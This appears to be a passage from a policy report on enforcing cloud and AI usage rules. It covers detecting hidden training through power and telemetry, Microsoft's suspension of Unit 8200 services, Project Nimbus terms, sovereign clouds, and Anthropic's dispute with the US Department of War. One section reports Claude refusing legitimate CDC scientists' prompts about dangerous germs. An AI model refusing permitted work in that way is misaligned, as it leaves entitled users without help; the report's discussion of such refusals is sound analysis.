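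A provider can put sensors on its own chips, but an outside inspector may only be able to measure a building's electricity supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulates the inspector's situation. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. In the simulation, a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm, and hiding it was expensive. The result still needs testing in a real data centre, and it applies only to synchronous training, in which all the chips keep in step.

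*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers a more hostile case, in which the inspector can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it. Its timing and memory measurements can indicate that a chip is really working, but an inspector would want to know much more.

An accurate detector can also raise mostly false alarms when hidden training is rare. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are secret training runs, with a detector that classifies 97% of each kind correctly. It will catch 97 of the secret runs but also flag 297 of the 9,900 innocent jobs, so about three out of four alarms will be false. Repeated checks would help if the errors were random, but a harmless program that resembles training will probably trigger an alarm every time. The provider therefore needs a way to follow up on alarms, such as asking the customer for an explanation.

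These experiments classify jobs by type, not purpose, so even a flawless training detector would classify the transcription of intercepted calls as ordinary inference. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the harder task of using providers' high-level data to tell whether an inference job involves malicious cyber activity.

### Encryption and privacy promises

Providers could learn what customers are doing by opening their files, but they have deliberately made that difficult. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption and let customers keep their own keys, which prevents the provider from reading stored data. They also offer confidential computing, which uses trusted execution environments to hide data while the processor works on it. Amazon's version limits its staff to a short list of maintenance commands,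 none of which gives access to customer data.

Encryption mainly takes away the provider's ability to confirm a suspicion. The provider can still see the account holder, the bill and the power draw. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing could eventually let customers prove a particular fact, such as which data they trained on, without revealing anything else. However, a customer breaking the rules would have little reason to volunteer such a proof.

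Even a provider that is technically able to read a customer's files may not always be allowed to under its own policies. Lu notes that all three companies limit when they may look at customer data. These limits have commercial value because banks, hospitals and the provider's own competitors would hesitate to use a cloud whose staff opened files on suspicion. A provider could reserve the right to inspect files after a serious allegation, but customers with confidential data might then go elsewhere.

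### When a provider monitors for the government

A US provider that inspects data to enforce its own policy generally raises no constitutional issue, because the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches binds only the government. This may change if the government tells the provider to search. Lu argues that courts may treat a provider as a government agent if it has no reason of its own to monitor customers. The provider's search would then count as the government's and might require a warrant, and a court could exclude the results from a criminal trial.

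Congress has handled this problem in the law on child sexual abuse images. Federal law requires providers to report such images if they find them, but does not require them to search. Many search anyway, and courts have mostly accepted that they have their own business reasons for doing so.

Customers' protection also depends on the type of information. US courts have traditionally given people little protection for records they hand over to a company, such as bank details and dialled numbers. Lu thinks this rule may cover records of computing use but not encrypted content, because a customer who encrypts its data has taken steps to keep it private. Lu also thinks that accepting the terms of service may count as consent to a search, depending on how clear and specific the terms are.

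Lu sees a separate problem under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The government can probably require providers to report routine figures, but an order to write software that decrypts customers' data would probably be compelled speech. This argument relies on treating code as expression.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers report foreign customers who were training large models with capabilities that could aid malicious cyber activity. Providers could easily have supplied a customer's name, address and payment details, but they could not have judged a model's capabilities from chip-hours. Lu points out that they might have had to examine the model's inputs or training data. The executive order behind the proposal is no longer in force, though a US rule of November 2026 also concerns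 remote access to chips.

Foreign customers have a weaker constitutional argument than domestic ones, since the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners' property abroad. A foreign army with files in a Dutch data centre, for example, would struggle to rely on it. Microsoft cited its own promise of privacy when it chose not to open the Israeli military's files.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

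Unit 8200 is an Israeli military intelligence unit that intercepts communications, much like the US National Security Agency. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure gave the unit room to store the calls of millions of people, up from the tens of thousands of suspects whose calls its own servers could hold. Microsoft said Nadella attended the meeting for only ten minutes and denied that its leaders had supported a surveillance project.

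In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to compile information from mass surveillance, including phone calls that it transcribed and translated. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products* reports that internal Microsoft data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200. A subscription is a separately managed and billed set of services, and a large customer can have hundreds of them.

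After an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm, Microsoft announced on 15 May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people. Microsoft (2025) based this conclusion on documents and interviews with dozens of employees. It also said that it could not see software that customers ran on their own servers or devices, or the Israeli government's cloud operations with other providers.

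On 6 August, *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200 kept recordings of millions of intercepted Palestinian calls in Microsoft's own cloud. The journalists had interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and *The Guardian* had obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to the documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

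Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The Israeli military replied that it complied with international law. After publication, it also denied having worked with Microsoft on storing or processing data.

Within days, the unit appears to have moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a later *Guardian* report carried by the *Irish Examiner*, cites intelligence sources who said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week would take an average of about 106 gigabits per second, which should stand out in any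 provider's traffic records, but Microsoft has not said whether it noticed the transfer.

On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. The investigators relied on Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open any of the ministry's files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, an email to staff on 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that they had found evidence supporting parts of *The Guardian*'s report, including details of the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions and services. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

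A provider can disable one service, such as translation, or one subscription, or everything the customer uses. Microsoft disabled a limited set of services used by one unit, and Smith told staff that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. A partial suspension like this spares the customer's legitimate work and preserves most of the provider's income, but the customer can move the forbidden work to its other accounts. A full suspension would close those accounts too, but it would also cut off people who had done nothing wrong. Some government contracts forbid suspension altogether.

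The Associated Press (AP) asked Microsoft how it would prevent the Israeli military from moving the surveillance to any of its hundreds of other subscriptions, but Microsoft would not answer. An Israeli security official told the AP anonymously that the suspension would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft employee who had campaigned against the company's work for the military, called the decision an unprecedented win but noted that most of the contract remained intact.

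### The review's outcome

In December 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Microsoft's lead privacy regulator in the EU, was assessing a complaint from the campaign group Eko that the company had illegally stored data used for Israeli military surveillance (AFP, 2025). Citing Microsoft employees, Eko also accused the company of helping to remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say*, 2025). If the regulator agreed, privacy law would make it risky for providers not to know what they are storing, even though it also makes them reluctant to look at customers' data.

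Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli business, left the company in May 2026 along with several other managers. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* attributes his departure to a separate review of how the Israeli branch dealt with the defence ministry, particularly how reliably it reported to headquarters. Ynet also writes that Microsoft's leaders apparently feared that other Israeli bodies were secretly breaking the company's terms with the local branch's knowledge. Microsoft declined to comment.

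Microsoft closed the main inquiry in June 2026 with a five-page report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which states that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft had given the ministry an opportunity to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. The report does not state whether the ministry took that opportunity, what the recordings contained, or whether anyone had checked the ministry's other subscriptions.

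Most of the changes promised in the report concern Microsoft's own staff and procedures. The company will review national security contracts more carefully before signing them and reassess existing work when a war or other event changes the circumstances. It will also examine how it manages employees with security clearances from foreign governments, give staff more guidance on acceptable use, and let them report concerns anonymously.

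Some shareholders consider this inadequate. In *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), Investor Advocates for Social Justice complains that the changes have no deadlines and that Microsoft did not disclose its specific findings. The group supports a proposal for a report on how well Microsoft detects misuse by customers such as armies. A similar proposal won just over 26% of the vote in 2025, and shareholders will vote on the new one on 8 December 2026.

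### Which steps of enforcement worked

Microsoft's biggest failure was not learning of the misuse sooner. The Associated Press had reported mass surveillance on Azure six months before *The Guardian* did, and Microsoft's first review found nothing wrong. That review depended heavily on what employees were willing to disclose. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, report that senior Microsoft figures later worried that some Israeli staff had not been fully open about what they knew. The inquiry also looked at whether staff felt torn between the company and their support for the military.

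Some Microsoft employees had probably guessed the purpose of Unit 8200's project. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of space and the files were audio, which made it "pretty clear what it is". Measuring chips or power would not have given Microsoft better evidence. But written records may have been less helpful than the staff, because the project's engineers had instructions not to refer to Unit 8200 by name, according to Ynet's account of the *Guardian* investigation.

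This could make the new reporting channel the most useful of Microsoft's changes, if employees trust it. The investor group argues that they may not, because employees had raised such risks since 2024 and Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests in 2025. Microsoft promises confidentiality and no retaliation to anyone who uses the channel.

Microsoft could tie the misuse to a customer comparatively easily. The ministry was a known customer with a contract, and Microsoft's own data linked particular subscriptions to the unit. Microsoft did not have to work out who was behind false accounts, as Anthropic did with the Chinese developers.

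Microsoft then reached a decision without reading any files, which suggests that business records can be enough once someone knows what to look for. Because it ran the service, it could also disable the subscriptions first and then ask the ministry to show that they had not been misused. A provider with weaker evidence would take a greater risk by doing this.

Microsoft suspended service 50 days after the *Guardian* report, which is quick compared with litigation but much too slow to catch data that left within days. It could have frozen the storage as soon as it had a credible allegation. That would have kept the recordings in its data centres, where a regulator might have been able to examine them, but it would also have cut off a defence ministry in wartime on the basis of a newspaper article.

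Providers can avoid this race by approving sensitive work in advance. Microsoft did something similar in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when it reviewed Israel's requests for emergency help in finding hostages, approving some and refusing others. Such close supervision is practical for a few weeks of special assistance but would be very expensive across hundreds of subscriptions.

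There is little sign that Microsoft prevented the work from continuing elsewhere. The investor group counts at least 635 active subscriptions held by the Israeli military. Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide*, citing Middle East Eye, reports that the defence ministry also has a Microsoft software contract until 2027. The reported plan to use Amazon would have put the recordings outside Microsoft's control anyway.

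The suspension's effect on the surveillance is unknown. Unit 8200 lost the use of some storage and AI services. It also apparently had to move a very large archive in a hurry, but it did so before the suspension, so the press report probably caused the move. The Israeli official's denial of any damage is weak evidence, because the military would want to play down its dependence on a foreign company either way. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that using Azure cost significantly more than buying servers would have, which suggests that the unit had other options.

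If so, the threat of suspension did little to deter the unit. The Israeli justice ministry had warned in 2022 that foreign courts might order cloud companies to restrict their services, and the unit went ahead anyway. Its expected loss, L in the deterrence condition, was probably little more than the cost and inconvenience of moving.

Microsoft could check its billing records, without opening any files, for signs that the unit had moved its work to the ministry's other subscriptions. If it did, those subscriptions' use of storage, transcription and translation probably rose after 25 September 2025. The company's final report does not include those usage figures.

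## Contracts and sovereign clouds that prevent a cut-off

Microsoft could disable Unit 8200's services because it ran the machines and its usual terms applied. Some customers negotiate terms that forbid the provider to suspend their service. The provider can still switch the service off, but doing so would breach the contract. Other customers buy clouds run by someone other than the provider, which can leave the provider unable to switch the service off.

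### Israel's terms for Google and Amazon

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a joint $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military. Much of the contract is secret, but Israel published a 63-page overview on its contracting website. According to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024), under the terms in the overview, only an "adjusted" service agreement applies and the government may use anything in the two companies' catalogues.

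Leaked papers from Israel's finance ministry, including a final version of the contract, contain a more explicit term that prohibits Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when that use breaches their terms of service. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* reports this, based on an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and *The Guardian*.

Google says its rules do apply. Its spokespeople have repeatedly said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. The company would not discuss the adjusted terms, which the finance ministry calls confidential.

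Both accounts may be partly right. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes two internal Google reports, one written before Google won the contract and one after. The later report indicates that Israel agreed to the acceptable use policy. But if Google's terms conflict with the government's requirements, the interpretation that favours the government prevails. Israel could therefore have accepted the policy without giving Google much power to enforce it.

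Suppose Google suspected a ministry of using image recognition to choose Palestinian homes for demolition. Google's standard terms ban uses that can cause serious harm, so it could normally investigate and suspend the service. Under the Nimbus terms as reported, it might never learn of the project, because according to its first report it would have "very limited visibility" into the government's activities. The terms also let Israel use the services for anything that does not violate the law that applies to it, which resembles the "all lawful uses" that the Pentagon later demanded of Anthropic. Suspending the service over a use the terms allow would breach the contract, so Google would probably first have to persuade an Israeli court that the project broke Israeli law.

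Google would also find it hard to leave. Israel can extend the contract to as long as 23 years and change its terms unilaterally. In December 2020, a Google lawyer warned executives that the company would be almost unable to sue Israel for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted use. When reporters asked whether Google could ever end the service, a finance ministry lawyer said the tender did not allow it.

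Google knew most of this before it bid. It estimated that a data centre built for Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, from banks and companies as well as the military. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal, advised it to withhold AI tools from the military. Google probably could not have followed that advice under a contract that made its whole catalogue available.

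In November 2026, *The Guardian* reported a use of Nimbus that resembles the Unit 8200 case. According to The Insider's summary of the report, *Израильская армия загрузила в облако Amazon 3,5 млн фотографий палестинцев*, the Israeli military moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to identify Palestinians with Amazon's face-recognition service. Sources said soldiers had used the photographs at temporary checkpoints in Gaza. Amazon replied that it cannot see what customers store. Similar press reporting led Microsoft to act, but if the leaked terms are accurate, Amazon has promised not to restrict the service.

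### Two cut-offs in 2025

Many customers who want protection from a cut-off worry less about a provider's usage rules than about foreign governments. Two events in 2025 added to this worry.

On 6 February, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). According to *Life under sanctions*, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the ICC throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the official and had never suspended its services to the court.

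That statement does not specify who disconnected Khan. A Microsoft witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the decision was the court's. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, the company later apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the ICC and asked the committee to correct the record. Nobody disputes that Khan lost the account, but who made the decision is still unclear. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* says the episode fuelled European fears that Trump could use American technology companies as a "kill switch" to cut off digital services.

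The second cut-off came after the EU imposed sanctions on 18 July on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner 49.13% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, which disrupted employees' email and Teams accounts. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. It complained that Microsoft was restricting access to Nayara's own data even though its licences were fully paid, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It also complained that Microsoft had acted on a "unilateral interpretation" of EU law, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025).

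WorldECR (2025) reports that the court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July and that Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. Nayara says the court closed the case in its favour. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* describes a narrower outcome, in which the court recorded that the immediate problem was solved, told Microsoft to address any further concerns and allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred. This leaves open whether Microsoft had the right to suspend the services.

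### Promises to keep the service running

Microsoft had tried to reassure European customers in April 2025, shortly before the Khan story broke. Brad Smith promised that the company would fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, as Fortune reported. If it lost, European partners would take over, using copies of Microsoft's code stored in Switzerland. The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans* adds that Microsoft would give those partners the legal right to use the code. The company planned to write the commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission to make it binding, according to Technology Record.

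Microsoft's promise covers only orders to stop cloud operations in Europe, so it may not cover the disconnection of one person under sanctions, and it would not have helped an Indian refinery. It also doesn't rule out suspending a customer for misuse. Five months after making it, Microsoft disabled services that Unit 8200 was using in the Netherlands.

### The parts of a sovereign cloud

Customers who want more than a contractual promise can buy a sovereign cloud, a service designed to limit control by foreign companies and governments. Suppliers use the term loosely, so it helps to look at each part of a service separately.

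| Part | Power that the technology supplier loses | What the customer still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Local operator | Closing a customer's account | The supplier's licence, updates and expert help |
| Local staff | Using employees abroad to shut the service down | The owner, if the supplier still owns the service |
| Customer-held keys | Reading stored data or handing over a readable copy | A provider that keeps the servers on |
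| Control over updates | Disabling or changing the system through an update | Security patches |
| Stored source code | Ending maintenance by keeping the code to itself | Engineers who understand the code, and new versions |
| Disconnected operation | Watching the system or switching it off remotely | Spare parts, new chips and new AI models |

S3NS, a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French defence company Thales, offers a cloud built on Google's technology that only EU companies operate, so S3NS decides whether to close a customer's account. It can still enforce usage rules, but only those in its own contracts, and it may be less willing than Google to enforce them against a European government.

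Amazon still owns its European Sovereign Cloud but employs only EU residents to operate it. Amazon says in *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* that the service is separate from its other clouds and could run indefinitely without communications from the rest of the world. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the service has an advisory board of five EU citizens, two of them independent of Amazon. Since Amazon employs the staff, it can presumably still suspend a customer for misuse. It is less clear what those employees would do if headquarters, acting on a US order, told them to disconnect a European ministry.

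Even when a cloud has local staff, the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities require a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, wherever the data is. In June 2025, Microsoft executives told the French Senate under oath that they could not guarantee that French citizens' data in EU data centres was safe from US agencies, according to PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns*.

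Customer-held keys offer better protection against such demands, because a provider without the key can hand over only encrypted files. But the keys do not keep the service running, so a ministry with the only key to its files still cannot open them if the provider turns off the servers.

An operator that controls updates can reject a harmful one, but it cannot safely refuse security patches for long. Attackers study published patches to find the flaws being fixed, then look for unpatched systems.

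An operator with the source code could write its own patches. In exceptional cases, Amazon gives selected EU-resident employees access to a copy of the code needed to maintain its sovereign cloud. But the code alone is not enough to maintain a system that thousands of people elsewhere built. The operator would also have to train engineers before an emergency and keep paying them when there was none.

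Disconnected operation goes furthest towards preventing a cut-off. On 20 October 2026, Microsoft expanded its sovereign cloud range with disconnected operation, AI tools that run locally, customer-held keys and European oversight of operators. Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) notes that customers can gain operational control this way without becoming independent of their supplier. A disconnected data centre still needs new disks and processors when the old ones fail, and its AI models become outdated unless someone brings in new ones.

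These dependencies give the supplier some leverage, but it is slow and imprecise. If Google withheld patches from S3NS because one ministry had misused the service, that ministry could continue the misuse for months while every other customer also became less secure.

### The EU's criteria

The European Commission tests companies that want to sell it cloud services for many of these dependencies. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) sets eight objectives, covering areas such as ownership, law, data, operations and supply chains. One factor is whether the provider can keep running securely "against requests to cease or suspend the service".

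For each objective, the Commission gives the bidder a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL), from SEAL-0 for complete foreign control to SEAL-4 for complete EU control. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* explains that a bidder's overall level is its lowest on any objective. The Commission also calculates a weighted score to compare bidders that reach the required minimum. Supply chains count for 20% of this score and environmental sustainability for 5%. A bidder with half marks for supply chains and full marks for everything else would score 90%, but it would still lose if its supply chains fell below the minimum level.

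In April 2026, the Commission used the framework to award contracts worth up to €180 million over six years. Three of the four winning bids, led by Post Telecom, STACKIT and Scaleway, reached SEAL-3, according to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026). The fourth, in which the Belgian company Proximus uses services from S3NS, reached SEAL-2, the minimum.

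The difference between SEAL-2 and SEAL-3 matters most after a break with the technology's owner. At SEAL-2, the service continues but receives no more updates or security patches. SEAL-3 requires a complete guarantee that operations will continue. The Commission's description of SEAL-3 services as immune from supply disruption by companies outside the EU seems too strong. According to its own guidance, foreign companies keep marginal control at that level, and SEAL-4 is not yet a useful standard because Europe depends on others for chips and hardware. A SEAL-3 provider might therefore be able to keep its existing servers running but not replace them.

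The levels also rely heavily on bidders' own declarations, which the Commission found laborious to check. It still wants to extend this approach, and in June 2026 it proposed a law that would require member states to assess sovereignty risks when they buy cloud services for critical public functions, as Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports.

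### Continuity for whom

Customers have a strong case for protecting themselves. ITPro's *US cloud 'kill switch' is as dangerous as ransomware, European businesses fear* reports a survey of 1,500 businesses in Britain, France and Germany, in which 55% said they could last no more than a day without cloud and digital services before having to shut down. Proton, the company behind Khan's new email service, ran the survey and benefits from such worries because it sells alternatives to American services, but the dependence is real. The Brussels Times' *US tech 'kill switch' risks undermining majority of EU defence systems* reports that the Future of Technology Institute, a Brussels think tank, studied 28 European countries and found that 23 had a medium or high risk of a US cut-off affecting their defence systems.

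Governments also want to settle such questions under their own law. The Netherlands blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider that supports the national login system. As Biometric Update's *From data residency to tech sovereignty* explains, the Dutch objected to placing the system under an American parent company at all, even though Kyndryl had not misused any data.

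Protections against arbitrary cut-offs also hinder justified ones. The Commission's criterion rewards resistance to suspension requests regardless of the reason for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has pressed Google and Amazon since late 2024 to address the risks of Nimbus. EFF says that Amazon ignored its letters and that Google promised answers but took no meaningful action. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that Google's admitted inability to screen Israel's use was contrary to the whole idea of due diligence.

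Contracts could forbid suspension on a foreign government's orders but allow it for serious misuse, perhaps after an independent body had confirmed the facts. This would separate the two situations better than Nimbus does. Local operators can also obey local courts. Such arrangements could work well against an abusive company or an agency that the courts can restrain. They would do much less against an abusive government that also writes the law defining abuse, which is the risk in the Nimbus terms.

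### A ready substitute

Terms against suspension and sovereign clouds mainly reduce p, the chance in the deterrence condition that the supplier will discover misuse and cut the customer off. Arranging a substitute in advance reduces L, the loss that a cut-off would cause. That loss is roughly

L = D × t + M

where D is the customer's loss for each day without the service, t is the number of days until a replacement works, and M is the cost of moving.

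In the earlier invented example, a customer would gain $50 million from misuse and lose $200 million from a cut-off. Suppose the loss consists of $2 million a day for 90 days plus $20 million for moving. If the customer has a tested standby that can take over in two days, it would lose only $24 million, so the threat of a cut-off would not deter it even if it were sure to be caught. Nor would the threat deter any customer that can move in less than 15 days, since its loss would be below $50 million.

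Few customers are that well prepared. In Proton's survey, two-thirds of businesses said they would switch provider if they lost access, but only 44% had a documented and regularly tested plan for keeping the business running. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Nayara quickly turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, for temporary communications. But a new email provider could not supply the data that Microsoft still held, which may be why Nayara also went to court. An up-to-date copy of the customer's own files is often the most valuable part of a standby.

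Substitutes can also make suppliers less willing to impose restrictions. Nimbus gave Israel both Google and Amazon as suppliers from the start. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, a Google employee pushing for the Israeli defence ministry to get more access to AI tools warned that the ministry might otherwise turn to Amazon, according to documents described in Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools*.

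A second supplier helps only if the same event would not cut off both. A customer can switch between Google and Amazon if one objects to its conduct, but a US sanctions order could bind both. A European cloud would offer more protection against such an order, but much less against EU sanctions like those on Nayara.

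## Models running on a customer's own systems

Unlike a cloud provider, a developer usually cannot switch off a model that runs on a customer's own systems. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, made unusually detailed information about one such arrangement public. To decide the case, a court had to find out whether Anthropic could interfere with its model, Claude, once the military had it.

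### What Anthropic handed over

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California described the arrangement in her order of 27 August 2026. Most of the technical facts come from sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, which the government did not rebut.

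Anthropic's role ends when it provides the model to the department or one of its main contractors, except that it responds to the department's feedback. The department and outside cloud companies then test the model with prompts that resemble the intended work, and compare its answers with those of people and with a baseline. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

Once in use, the model does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a complete replacement, which the department tests before deciding whether to install it.

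The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited version of these, which gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the safeguard cannot affect the model's answers. If an analyst used Claude Gov to search Americans' phone records, a high score might appear in a government log, but only the government could act on it.

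Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions were part of what the court called "a purely contractual limit".

This makes p, the chance of discovery and a cut-off, very small in the deterrence condition. The companies hosting Claude Gov may have had more power than its developer if their contracts let them switch off the servers.

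### Refusals that remain after delivery

Anthropic cannot reach Claude Gov after delivery, but it decides beforehand how the model will behave. According to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in the same dispute, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic has blocked Claude from certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and trains it to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. The effects of training are in the weights, so they do not depend on a connection to Anthropic.

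In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version of the model instead of one tailored to government work. CDC scientists have good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, but a model trained to avoid helping bioweapon makers may refuse to answer. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to give the CDC suitable access. Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome or suspected malice.

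The commercial version's live safeguards may have caused some of these refusals, so the episode is imperfect evidence about the effects of training alone. It still illustrates a weakness of restrictions that work without the supplier. A model's response depends mainly on what the user tells it, so it may refuse a legitimate scientist who sounds like a dangerous one. With surveillance, it is more likely to make the opposite mistake and help with a prohibited request. An analyst can ask a model to match names with phone numbers without mentioning that the people are Americans or that nobody has a warrant. Trained refusals are therefore much better at enforcing a ban on nerve gas recipes than a ban on mass surveillance.

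### From two prohibitions to a ban

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, from December until early March.

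On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Around that time, an Anthropic executive asked one of the department's software suppliers about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei later assured the department that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in that operation.

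Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department or its partners. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

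The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months while the department found a replacement.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In the California case, the only analysis supporting the designation was a four-page memo by Michael. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's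 chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and applied the ban to contractors' work for the department.

Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions" of dollars, at least ten times as much. The customer, which had far more leverage than the supplier, threatened a cut-off to remove a usage restriction. Such threats usually come from suppliers trying to enforce one.

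Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the two laws to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military AI purchases during an active conflict. Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in August, but the D.C. Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one in September.

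### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Both laws let the department exclude risky suppliers of information technology, and their definitions of risk share much of their wording.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | The same, except that it adds "extract data" and ends with "otherwise manipulate" |
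| Is a bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's control after delivery | None | Not needed, since Anthropic trains the model and supplies new versions |
| Freedom of speech | Unlawful retaliation | No violation, because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
| Due process | Violated, because Anthropic had no warning and the government showed no urgency | Satisfied by prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
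| Outcome | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

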